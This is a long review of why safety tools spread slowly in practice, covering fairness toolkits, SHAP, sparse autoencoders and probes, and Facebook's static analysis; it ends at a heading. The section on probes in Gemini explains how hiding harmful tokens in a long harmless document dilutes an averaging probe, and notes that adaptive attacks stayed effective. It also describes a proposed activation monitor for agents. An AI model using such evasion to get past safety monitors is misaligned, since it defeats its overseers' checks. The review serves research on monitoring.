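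### Toolkits as checklists

*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) tried to separate the effect of the toolkits from the habits of the people using them by interviewing 30 practitioners. Some already used Fairlearn or AIF360. The others described how they would handle a modelling task, took a tutorial on one of the toolkits and then did another task. The researchers could therefore compare users with non-users, and non-users before and after they learned about a toolkit.

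The toolkits made participants more aware of fairness metrics and more likely to use them. They had no effect on whether participants thought about other kinds of harm, such as a dataset that invades privacy or a model that nobody should build. The toolkits could also encourage what Balayn and colleagues call a checkbox culture, in which people run the metrics without thinking about what the metrics leave out.

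A long list of metrics makes this easier. According to a later review that Balayn co-wrote, many practitioners in the 2023 research ran all the metrics in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair. In the tutoring example, a school could report that it reached 80% of students in need in both groups without mentioning that boys got twice as many places.

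Balayn and colleagues found that training and employers' incentives also affected how carefully people used the toolkits, so better software would probably solve only part of the problem. Their participants were unpaid volunteers who typically joined to learn about the harms of AI or to help science, and some came from the toolkits' own chat channels, so ordinary users with a deadline may well be less reflective.

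### Habit and expected usefulness

In *From Expectation to Habit*, Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) surveyed 181 people with experience in the software industry to test which factors predict toolkit use. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About 39% lived in the United States and 24% in Britain. The survey followed a standard theory of technology acceptance, which extends the one Hardy and colleagues used to interpret their interviews about benchmarks.

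The strongest predictor of intending to use a toolkit was the belief that it would help with the job (a standardised coefficient of 0.465), followed by habit (0.323). Habit was the strongest predictor of how often people actually used one, with a reported coefficient of 0.543, compared with 0.161 for intention. The paper's other statistics for the same relationship imply about 0.45 for habit, so two digits may have been swapped, but habit would still rank first.

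Ease of use, colleagues' opinions and support from the organisation had no statistically significant effect. Voria and colleagues conclude that practitioners are largely self-driven, and recommend building toolkits into daily routines so that using them becomes a habit.

The recommendation is sensible, but the survey is weak evidence for it. People who use a toolkit every week will say that using it has become a habit, so the correlation doesn't show that creating a habit would increase use. All the answers about habit, intention and use also came from the same short questionnaire.

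The result on organisational support has a similar limit. Voria and colleagues gave priority to people already familiar with fairness toolkits at work. Someone whose employer had never allowed time for fairness testing would have been less likely to be sampled, so support could matter a lot for starting to use a toolkit and still make little difference within this group. The researchers also left out the theory's question about price, because most of the toolkits are free. Using them mainly takes engineers' time, so the survey doesn't measure whether practitioners think the benefit is worth it.

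### How use changed after 2022

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners in companies, published from 2019 to August 2025. Responsible AI is the usual name in industry for work on fairness, explainability, privacy and safety. The review reports that practitioners knew little about fairness toolkits before 2022 but have used them in their daily work since 2023, for example to audit their companies' products.

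The review cites only about five studies for each half of this claim. One early study, by Deng and colleagues in 2022, accepted only people who had never used a fairness toolkit, so it can't show how many other practitioners had. At least one of the later studies interviewed fairness specialists, who are the most likely to use toolkits. Some of the apparent change may therefore come from who the researchers talked to. Balayn and colleagues found 20 people with toolkit experience in the spring of 2022, before the supposed change, partly by looking in the toolkits' own chat channels.

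Better evidence comes from Vaast, who interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. According to the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, the practitioners felt that their field had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Because Vaast interviewed the same people both times, a different sample can't explain the result. But the result concerns attitudes, and the practitioners could have taken ethics more seriously without using a toolkit such as Fairlearn.

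Toolkit use probably grew. Researchers in the early studies often had to introduce the toolkits themselves, while participants in several later studies had already adapted them to their own work. Nobody has measured the growth, though, and total use may still be small. Fairlearn's monthly download count, for instance, was only about 2% of SHAP's, although the two counts are probably from different years.

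The growth also mostly concerns older kinds of AI. Most of the 161 studies dealt with models that predict outcomes, such as whether someone will repay a loan. Practitioners who build chatbots told researchers that standard fairness libraries didn't help them assess toxic or invented answers.

Five of the nine people who wrote the review worked at Microsoft Research, where Fairlearn began, and all nine had published studies that were eligible for inclusion. They had some reason to see progress, but they gave equal space to the remaining problems.

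### Time, staff and training

More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development, and more than 120 report that practitioners lack the necessary expertise, even when this work is part of their job. At least 81 therefore report both problems.

These complaints continued as toolkit use grew. Of the studies, 54 came out before 2023. Even if all 54 mentioned low priority, at least 67 of the 107 later studies must have too, and the same is true of missing expertise.

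The main effect of low priority is that fairness work gets too little time and too few people. Fairness teams often have to follow the product team's schedule, which leaves time for only a superficial check. Companies tend to assign their engineers to the product first. Leaders may also resist work that costs money or delays a launch. Fairness work is particularly hard for start-ups, because they are trying to survive and rarely have a separate team for it.

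The gaps in expertise are quite basic. Interview studies from 2021 to 2025 found that people who wanted to use fairness toolkits often didn't understand the difference between disparate impact and equal opportunity, the two measures that give conflicting results in the tutoring example. Few of them would have learned it at university. In Anaconda's 2021 survey, only 17% of educators said they taught ethics in data science, and 16% of students said they were learning it.

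Much of the evidence on priority and expertise is self-reported by practitioners. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 used surveys. Only two ran controlled experiments. People who agree to be interviewed about responsible AI probably care about it more than most, so these studies may overstate how many practitioners use toolkits. They may also overstate practitioners' frustration, since people who care about the work are most likely to mind when their employer neglects it. Some practitioners may also blame a lack of time because that is easier than admitting they aren't interested.

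Counting studies overstates their agreement. A study with 27 interviewees can be counted because a few of them mentioned a problem, and the count doesn't show how serious the problem was. The studies also cover a narrow part of the world. Only nine included participants from Asia, and the review gives two figures for the share with American participants, about 80% and 38%.

Still, complaints this common over six years are hard to dismiss. A company could test whether a lack of time and training limits toolkit use by giving some randomly chosen teams a trained colleague and a fixed number of hours for fairness testing, then comparing their toolkit use with that of the other teams.

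### What got companies to test for fairness

The best-supported explanation for the slow adoption of fairness toolkits is a lack of skills and of people responsible for fairness work. In early studies, fairness testing usually depended on an enthusiastic individual. One study found developers who had started informal checks after "water cooler conversations". Studies from 2023 onwards describe dedicated jobs and in-house procedures, which appeared at about the same time as regular toolkit use. This timing is consistent with the explanation, although new regulation could have caused both changes.

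The externality explanation also has some support. The people harmed by a biased model are often job or loan applicants, and the company that builds the model may lose nothing when the model wrongly rejects them. Practitioners reported that managers gave fairness more attention when customers asked about it or a new law was coming. In the 2022 survey by Deng and colleagues, 22 of 24 respondents said that demand from stakeholders was important in deciding whether to test for fairness.

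But holding a company responsible for the harm doesn't seem to be enough. Laws on discrimination or privacy already apply in finance, healthcare and human resources. According to the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, companies in these fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned it to people who knew how to do it, so the testing remained improvised. New York City's bias audit law is a more direct test of what a legal requirement can do.

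Practitioners also had good reasons to find the toolkits inadequate. More than 100 of the 161 studies report that responsible-AI tools and guidelines are too general for real projects. A hospital and a bank need different definitions of fairness, and most fairness toolkits help check a finished model's predictions but don't help with earlier choices, such as which data to collect. Many experienced users adapted the toolkits rather than giving up on them, which suggests that poor quality isn't the whole explanation. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, studied a similar process with a fairness checklist, which practitioners had to tailor to their own products before it was much use.

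The evidence on effort is mixed. Ten of the 11 participants in the 2022 study said they would need a toolkit to fit easily into their existing work, and eight noticed that Fairlearn resembled scikit-learn, which they already used. Voria and colleagues found no significant effect of ease of use, but in their data it overlapped considerably with expected usefulness, so the two are hard to separate. A company could turn on a toolkit by default and run it every night, but a person would still have to choose the groups to compare and the metric.

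Visible results also seem to help. Fairlearn used to have a dashboard showing differences between groups, and six of the 11 participants said it was useful. Some thought it would help them persuade colleagues who weren't engineers. Fairlearn's developers had stopped working on the dashboard by the time the study was published. Early fairness testing also often followed a public scandal, as one would expect if companies found it hard to see the benefit of prevention.

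### Whether practitioners learned to use the toolkits well

Using fairness toolkits regularly has not reliably made practitioners competent with them. The review describes fairness specialists who have built their own testing procedures, and some teams now check their data for bias before training a model. Other practitioners still make the mistakes that researchers saw in 2022. Interviews published as late as 2025 found people confusing basic metrics, and studies from 2023 to 2025 found similar misuse of tools that explain a model's predictions. *Harmful Impacts of ML* (Balayn, 2025) found that developers had no common standard for thinking about or handling harm, and that some of their practices were questionable.

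Wider use of fairness toolkits may even have lowered their users' average skill. When few people used the toolkits, many were enthusiasts who had sought them out. Once a company requires a fairness check before every launch, people with no interest in fairness have to run one too, and the easiest way to finish is to copy the example code and report a metric that looks good.

No study has measured competence the same way twice, so it isn't known whether the typical user has improved. Researchers could find out fairly easily by giving the Portuguese tutoring task to a new group of practitioners and counting how many still start by deleting the column for sex.

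## Interpretability tools: SHAP, sparse autoencoders and probes

Interpretability tools are meant to explain a model's behaviour, such as why a bank's model rejected a particular woman. A fairness toolkit can show that the model rejects more women than men, but not why it rejected her. Some interpretability tools change the inputs and record what happens to the outputs, while others examine the numbers the model computes along the way.

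Data scientists widely use SHAP, which explains a model's predictions in terms of its inputs. Sparse autoencoders and linear probes instead analyze the model's internal activations. Sparse autoencoders have attracted much research, but few practitioners use them. Linear probes are older and much simpler, and Google now runs them on requests to its Gemini models.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

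SHAP is a Python package that scores how much each input feature moved a prediction up or down. The scores are Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction.

Suppose a bank's model uses only income and payment history to predict how likely an applicant is to default on a loan. One applicant has a low income and has missed a payment.

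| What the model knows about the applicant | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 10% |
| Low income only | 16% |
| Missed payment only | 20% |
| Both features | 36% |

Together the two features add 26 percentage points, but the share that each one adds depends on the order. If the model learns the income first, income adds 6 points and the missed payment then adds 20. In the other order, the missed payment adds 10 points and income adds 16. The Shapley value is the average over both orders. Writing v for the prediction based on the features in brackets, the value for income is

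½[v(income) − v(neither)] + ½[v(both) − v(missed payment)] = ½(6) + ½(16) = 11.

The missed payment gets the other 15 points.

Most models need a value for every feature, so to leave one out, SHAP substitutes values from other applicants and averages the resulting predictions. The number of feature combinations also grows quickly, passing a million at 20 features, so SHAP usually estimates the scores from a sample of them.

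The scores show how each feature affects the model's prediction, not whether it affects the real outcome. The applicant's missed payment raised the model's estimate by 15 points, but it may have no effect on whether the applicant repays. *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2023) lists the inability to infer causes among SHAP's limits, along with its handling of features that depend on each other. If a model uses both job and income, for instance, SHAP can combine one person's job with another's income and produce a surgeon on the minimum wage. The model's prediction for that person means very little.

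The main alternative to SHAP is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It makes many slightly altered copies of one applicant's data, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation. LIME explains one prediction at a time, whereas SHAP users can also combine scores from many applicants to see which features matter most overall.

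### Why SHAP spread

SHAP needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. A data scientist can make a SHAP chart with a few lines of code. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) points out that SHAP also has a fast algorithm for models built from many decision trees. Companies often use these models on tables of customer data.

Convenience seems to matter more to users than scientific support. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 24 had used feature attribution, the family that includes SHAP and LIME. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing a method. Easy implementation or good documentation was mentioned by 18, popularity by 16 and rigorous research by 10. Choosing a tool because it is popular is the imitation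 effect in the Bass model.

SHAP also helps the people who install it. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 30 people at some 20 organisations about their use of explanations. Shapley values were the most common feature-importance score, and the main users were engineers checking their own models before release. Fiddler Labs, a company that sells such tools, also led about 20 interviews for the study with data scientists who didn't yet use them. One data scientist had a model with 60 features and wondered whether five would work just as well. SHAP can help answer that question the same day, which is a quicker benefit than most preventive innovations offer.

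Clients and regulators give companies another reason to use SHAP. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Four said that explaining their models was a legal or regulatory requirement, and three of these used SHAP or LIME to meet it. Banks in Bhatt and colleagues' study had to put every model through an internal audit. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, though, only three of 34 respondents named compliance as a goal, compared with 18 who wanted to debug a model and 20 who wanted to increase trust in it. The law probably helped SHAP spread in finance and insurance, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason companies use SHAP elsewhere.

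SHAP is an unusual safety tool because it benefits the bank as well as loan applicants. It can reveal that a model relies on something it shouldn't, which protects applicants, and it also gives the bank a better model and an easier audit. Its wide use therefore fits the externality explanation.

Many data scientists use explainability tools, but their companies don't necessarily explain their models or show the explanations to anyone else. Only 10% of Anaconda's respondents had explainability measures in place in 2021. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) reports that only one of 42 practitioners mentioned using explanations in a live product to increase trust. Of the 14 people Habiba and colleagues interviewed, eight had no standard practice for explaining their models, although two of those eight used SHAP values for some purposes. Ten of the 14 said explaining models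 to people without technical training was hard.

SHAP's users aren't especially satisfied either. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who worked on explaining language software, about two thirds of them in industry. Eight used SHAP and seven used LIME, yet 11 of the 15 said their methods weren't sufficient for their goals. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the milder question of whether explanations had helped, 26 of 34 respondents said they had, at least moderately. Both samples are small, and people who dislike explanation tools are less likely to volunteer for a study of them. But together they suggest that poor quality alone doesn't stop a safety tool from spreading, because practitioners will keep using a tool they consider inadequate if it is easy to run and somewhat useful.

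SHAP may be used less as companies replace prediction models with language models. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees found the usual methods infeasible on large language models because the models are so large and complex. If one explanation takes a thousand runs of the model, it costs a fraction of a cent for a small loan model but perhaps several dollars for a long prompt to a large language model. The result would be a score for each word of the prompt, which might not explain much about a three-page answer.

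### Whether data scientists understand the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested how well data scientists use these tools. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then built six such problems into a dataset about people's incomes. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. A model trained on this data then predicted suspiciously high incomes at exactly that age.

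Eleven data scientists explored the data and a model trained on it. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so users can plot the curves directly. All eleven got a printed tutorial and questions that pointed towards the problems.

The 11 participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems. Four noticed something odd about age 38, and only one noticed that the same type of employer appeared in the data under three different names. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One GAM user saw the spike at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Several trusted the tools because they were public and popular, including a SHAP user who admitted not fully understanding what SHAP values were.

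Only three of the 161 studies in the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues used this method of watching practitioners at work.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, who saw charts from either SHAP or the GAM. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared the most important. Respondents who saw these charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did, and few in either group mentioned any suspicions. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not.

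Only 5.6% of respondents accurately described the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for the chart of overall importance. About half didn't understand the axes at all.

These figures cover both tools, so they don't show how people did with SHAP alone. GAM users read the charts more accurately than SHAP users, but five of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, which makes the GAM software in the study. Survey respondents also had no stake in the model and couldn't explore the data. A bank's data scientists know their own data better and might well notice a strange spike at age 38. Even so, the result on the axes is hard to attribute to unfamiliar data, because the tutorial explained the axes.

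People with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. This suggests training would help, though the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

SHAP's charts may be part of why it spread. In Rogers's terms they are visible results, which a data scientist can paste into a presentation for a manager. But a data scientist who can't read the charts can paste them just as easily. Checking an explanation is hard even for people who try. Of Moshkovitz and colleagues' 34 respondents, 15 said they didn't know how to check one, and eight had either not checked whether their explanations matched the model's real behaviour or assumed that they did.

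### How probes and sparse autoencoders work

Inside a language model, each token of text becomes a long list of numbers at every layer. This list is the activation, h. A linear probe turns it into a single score:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Suppose h is (2, −1, 3), w is (0.5, 1, 1) and b is −2. The score is 1 − 1 + 3 − 2 = 1. The logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), converts this to a probability of 73%.

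To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher collects prompts labelled as harmful or harmless, runs the model on them, records its activations, and finds the weights that best separate the two groups. An activation has thousands of numbers, but the probe is still tiny compared with the model.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labels. It is a small neural network that rewrites h as a much longer list, z, in which nearly every number is zero, and then tries to rebuild h from it:

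z = φ(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The function φ sets most of the values to zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ so that the rebuilt activation ĥ stays close to the original while z has few non-zero entries. Researchers hope that each position in z, which they call a feature, will correspond to one recognisable concept. To identify that concept, they collect the texts that activate the feature most strongly and often ask a language model to write a label.

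A feature for California, for example, should be active on sentences about Los Angeles and inactive on recipes. If it is, a researcher can also try to steer the model by adding the feature's direction to its activations. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) steered a small version of Google's open model Gemma with a California feature. At a moderately high strength, two of the model's four answers contained broken or repeated fragments of words. At a very high strength, all four became repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento".

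### Who can use them

Most product teams can't use sparse autoencoders or probes, because they reach a closed model through the provider's API and never see its activations. Such a team could run an open model on the same messages and probe that one, but then it would have to pay for a second language model.

Even with an open model, a team that wants to train a probe needs labelled examples and someone who can choose a suitable layer. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, though a team can skip this step if someone has already published one for the same model, as Google has for its Gemma models. Interpreting an SAE's features takes considerable expertise.

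The software is also split among many libraries. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared them in August 2026 on seven operations: steering, SAE analysis, probing, recording activations, attribution (estimating how much each component contributed to an output), patching (replacing an activation with one from another run) and analysing attention (the mechanism by which a model relates words to each other).

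| Library | Built in | Needs extra code or another package | No support found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | recording, attribution, patching, attention | steering, SAEs, probing | none |
| pyvene | recording, patching, steering, SAEs | attention, probing | attribution |
| nnsight | recording, patching | attribution, attention, steering, SAEs, probing | none |
| SAELens | recording, SAEs | attribution, patching, attention, steering | probing |
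| Murano | all seven | none | none |

Bayat Makou and colleagues made Murano, which combines several existing libraries, and they also chose the seven operations, so its perfect score isn't surprising. The other rows are more informative. A researcher who wants to find a feature with SAELens and then measure its effect with TransformerLens may have to convert one library's output into a format the other accepts. In one example, Murano needed 13 code statements and SAELens needed 24, though Bayat Makou and colleagues say such counts don't measure how easy a library is to use.

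The libraries also leave more work to the user than SHAP does. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) counts the ready-made interpretability methods in each library. Captum, which like SHAP mostly scores input features, had more than 35 and was the most widely used for models built with PyTorch, the main software for neural networks. TransformerLens had none. It gives researchers access to a model's internals but leaves them to design the experiment. It also works only on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and uses extra memory to convert each model to a common format. Poupart built a competing library and chose which features to compare, but the difference between Captum and TransformerLens is large.

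Merging the libraries would save researchers time but probably wouldn't lead many product teams to use them, because these teams lack access to the activations and often don't have a question they could answer with the libraries. Research on a model's internals may also be worthwhile even if no practitioners use it. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who think explanation methods rarely influence real work, explicitly exempt research aimed mainly at understanding how these models work from this criticism.

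### The dispute over whether sparse autoencoders are useful

SAEs became very popular with researchers. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31% were about concept-based explanations, the category that includes SAEs, compared with 18% about feature attribution, the type of method practitioners mostly use.

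The best-known challenge to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came from Google DeepMind, one of the groups that had invested most in them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues there announced that they were giving SAE research a lower priority. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, they should already beat simpler methods at some useful task. They tested this on detecting harmful intent in prompts to a Gemma model, using new datasets and new jailbreaks to see whether each detector had learned something general.

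An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features fitted them well, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of that gap. Linear probes also did worse on activations reconstructed by the SAE, which suggests that the SAE was losing information relevant to harmful intent.

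This was only one task, and it arguably favoured probes, because a probe learns from examples labelled for exactly what it has to detect, while an SAE learns its features without reference to any particular task. The SAE didn't make up for this disadvantage on unfamiliar prompts. The DeepMind team had expected it to, because a few meaningful features should pick up fewer accidental patterns.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match probes built on SAE features. They had published more hopeful results a few months earlier, and described the new ones as "substantially more negative" in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

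The obvious alternative to steering a model with an SAE is to ask for a topic in the prompt. *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering. *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), a reply, argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It uses AxBench's ratings, with labels from Stack Exchange forums, on two layers of a Gemma model. The reply weakens the claim that SAEs are inherently bad at steering, but a result on one model gives a product team little reason to switch from writing a better prompt, which takes a minute and works through an API.

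The better argument for SAEs is that they can reveal things nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe for harmful intent finds only harmful intent. Using SAE features, the DeepMind team found that harmful and harmless prompts in its training data differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. The team then cleaned the data, which probably made the ordinary probe look better too. Smith and colleagues still recommend SAEs for this kind of exploratory debugging. But Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods even for this purpose, so it isn't clear how much SAEs add.

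The dispute supports the explanation that developers adopt these tools slowly because the tools don't work well enough. The DeepMind team had the model weights, computing power and skills that most companies lack, and still turned to other work. It didn't give up on SAEs entirely, and said it might return to them if somebody fixed the main problems. A product team that never tried SAEs probably missed little.

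### Probes in Gemini

Smith and colleagues were surprised at how well linear probes worked, and suggested using them for monitoring that takes little compute. Four of them later worked on *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes research behind the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. Google uses these probes to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because a criminal and a security engineer may both ask the model to find the flaw in a login page.

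Cost was a major reason for using probes. A company can have a second language model check every request, but this could double the cost if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe uses activations that the first model already computes, so it adds only a small calculation. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of a probe at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language-model check, with similar accuracy.

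Combining the probe with a language model gave the best results. The probe classifies a request by itself when its score is very high or very low, and uncertain cases go to the language model. If a language-model check costs a tenth of a cent and the service gets a million requests a day, checking every request that way would cost $1,000 a day.

| Method | Requests sent to the language model | Cost per day |
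|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 100% | $1,000 |
| Probe only | 0% | less than $0.10 |
| Probe, then language model | 2% | about $20 |
| Probe, then language model | 8% | about $80 |

The 2% version matches Kramár and colleagues' finding that a combined system could beat the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The 8% version had a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. These costs exclude the engineers' time, which a company with few users would have to spread over far fewer requests.

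The near-perfect results of 2025 didn't fully carry over to a real product. Smith and colleagues had avoided long jailbreaks because they slowed the experiments, and the probes turned out to be seriously weak on long prompts. A simple probe averages its score over all the tokens. Suppose each harmful token scores 4 and each harmless one −1. A prompt with 50 of each averages 1.5, so a probe that flags anything above zero catches it. If somebody hides the same 50 harmful tokens in an otherwise harmless 10,000-token document, the average falls to about −0.98 and the probe misses them.

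Training on long prompts would have helped, but it cost more than ten times as much. Kramár and colleagues instead designed probes that rely on the highest-scoring tokens or short passages, so that harmless text can't dilute the signal. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google AI system that searches for better programs, to look for new designs, one of which outperformed the earlier types of probe. If such searches become routine, building a good probe may take less expertise.

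Kramár and colleagues report that their probing techniques didn't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. The published work also tests probes only on users' requests, not on Gemini's answers.

Probes were easier to deploy than SAEs partly because Google already had the activations and a specific harm to detect, so engineers could measure how often the probe was wrong. A probe also works without anyone interpreting its weights. In this role it is closer to a guardrail than to an explanation, and it might have spread less if users had needed to understand it.

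Google's decision is also some evidence against a simple version of the externality explanation, because the victims of a cyberattack are mostly strangers to Google. The company may have been protecting its reputation or preparing for regulation. The low extra cost per request may also matter, since even a small benefit to Google would cover it.

### Monitoring agents from the inside

Researchers are now trying similar methods on agents. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) of the British bank Barclays propose a monitor that examines a model's activations just before each action. One probe estimates whether the agent needs a tool, such as a database search, and another estimates whether the next action carries low, medium or high risk. A company could then allow the action, send it to a person for review or block it.

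The monitor passes the activations through an SAE, then applies the probes to the resulting features. Tatsat and Shater tested it on two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. Like the DeepMind team, they found that a probe on the raw activations predicted better, but they kept the SAE because its features have labels that an auditor can read. When the monitor flags a payment, the bank could see which features triggered the flag, such as ones related to account details or outgoing messages.

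This could be a good reason for a bank to accept some loss of accuracy, but only if the labels are right. A language model wrote them from examples of text that activated each feature. Tatsat and Shater also switched off important features to see how the monitor's predictions changed. They acknowledge that this shows which features the monitor relies on, but not which ones cause the agent to act. An auditor could easily confuse the two, much as Kaur and colleagues' participants misread their charts.

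The risk probe may not be necessary. Tatsat and Shater used groups of keywords to assign risk levels to actions. The high-risk actions included sending messages and logging in to accounts. An ordinary program can recognise those actions from the agent's request and hold them for approval. This would also work with a closed model.

The probe for whether the agent needs a tool is more promising. If an agent quotes a share price from memory when it should have looked it up, an ordinary program has no tool request to check. The model's activations might still indicate that it needed the tool.

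The paper describes a research prototype tested on recorded tasks, not a system that Barclays runs. To use it with a closed model, a company would need the provider to run the probes and return their scores with each answer. The provider would need little extra computation, since it already has the activations, but the company would still have to decide what the agent should do when a score is high.

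## Static analysis at Google and Facebook: warnings moved into code review

Developers of ordinary software also neglected free safety tools for years, including static analysis tools, which look for likely bugs in code without running it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), written by engineers who build such tools, describes a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. One line of code stored the result of a function and the next line used it, but in rare cases the function returned nothing, which could crash the program. The cause was several functions away, so someone reading the two lines would probably have missed it. Facebook's tool found the bug by working out what each function could return.

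Similar bugs can go undetected for decades if nobody runs the tools. *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* (Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1991 flaw in the X server, software that draws windows on many Linux computers. The flaw could let an ordinary user take full control of some systems. Developers found it with the free tool cppcheck only around the start of 2014, although cppcheck had existed since 2009 and older tools could have found it too.

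Google and Facebook got their engineers to act on thousands of static analysis warnings after earlier attempts had failed. Facebook's experience is especially useful because the company changed how engineers received the warnings but kept the analysis the same.

### What developers disliked about the tools

Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers, of whom 16 worked at one large company and four were graduate students with industry experience. All 20 thought the tools were beneficial, but most had several complaints:

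- Nineteen had trouble understanding the results. One developer got a warning about a line of code but couldn't tell why the line was bad or what to write instead.
- Seventeen found the tools hard to customise. Many wanted to set one warning aside for later without turning off every warning of that type.
- Fifteen said the tools fitted badly into their work, for example because they were slow or because the results appeared in a separate window. One said that "if it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it".
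- Fourteen disliked the output, including the false alarms and the number of warnings, which can reach the thousands on a large project.

False alarms were a common complaint, but not the most common one. Some developers said they would mind them less if the tools presented results better. Everyone in the study had used static analysis, so the interviews can't show how many other developers had never heard of it. They also can't show which complaint kept people from using the tools.

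### Infer at Facebook

Facebook uses a tool called Infer to check its mobile apps and some of its server code. At first, it ran Infer every night on the whole Android codebase. The Infer team went through the warnings and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false alarms.

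The team then moved the warnings into code review, where engineers read and discuss a colleague's change before it joins the main codebase. When an engineer submits a change, Infer analyses it in about 15 to 20 minutes. It normally discards warnings that also applied to the old code and posts the rest as comments in the review tool. Developers fixed more than 70% of the issues Infer reported this way.

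Facebook's developers gave the Infer team two reasons for the difference. One was the effort of switching between tasks. Suppose an engineer writes photo-upload code on Monday morning and gets a comment that afternoon that the upload crashes if a photo has no date. The fix may take two minutes. If the same warning arrives three weeks later, when the engineer is working on messages, they have to reopen the old code, remember how it works, test it again and get another review. The other reason was relevance. The author of a new change is usually the right person to fix it, but the author of an old bug may have moved to another team or left the company.

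The result fits the effort explanation much better than the alternatives. Poor quality can't explain why developers originally ignored the warnings, since most were apparently correct. An externality can't easily explain it either, because Facebook bore much of the harm from crashes in its own apps both before and after the change.

The sample of 20 to 30 issues is small, but chance is very unlikely to explain the low fix rate. If developers had been willing to fix 70% of them, the probability that they would fix two or fewer out of 20 would be well under one in a million.

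A more serious problem with the comparison is that the nightly runs covered old bugs, while code review normally showed only new ones. Old bugs tend to be less harmful, because testing and user complaints have already exposed many of the worst. In a Google survey about one group of errors, developers considered 74% of those caught while writing new code to be real problems, compared with 21% of those in existing code. So some of Infer's improvement probably came from reporting bugs that were more worth fixing. The 70% also includes every change that made a warning go away, whether or not the bug would ever have affected a user.

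### When engineers wanted the warnings

In 2016, Facebook's Infer team was developing static analysis to find data races, bugs in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one changes it. Engineers on the Android app heard about the project and asked for the tool before it was ready. They wanted the app to do more work in parallel so that it would scroll more smoothly, but this meant converting hundreds of classes (units of code), which might introduce data races. The Infer team had planned to launch in about a year, but instead built a simpler version sooner.

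Developers made more than 2,500 fixes with this tool in the year to March 2018. One of the Android engineers said the conversion would not have been tenable without Infer. The tool prevented bugs, but it also let the engineers make a change they already wanted, so it had some of the appeal of a capability tool. They fixed only about half of the data races it reported, but said they appreciated the reports because such bugs are hard to find by other means. A lower fix rate doesn't necessarily mean a tool is less useful.

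Facebook's security engineers did use lists of warnings effectively. They use a separate tool, Zoncolan, to find security and privacy flaws in the more than 100 million lines of code behind the company's website. They search its warnings on a dashboard and send the important ones to product teams. In six months, this process found 122 severe flaws in existing code, and checks during code review stopped another 211. Product engineers had ignored Infer's list, but finding flaws was the security engineers' job. This supports the explanation that safety tools go unused when nobody is responsible for them.

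### Google's failed attempts

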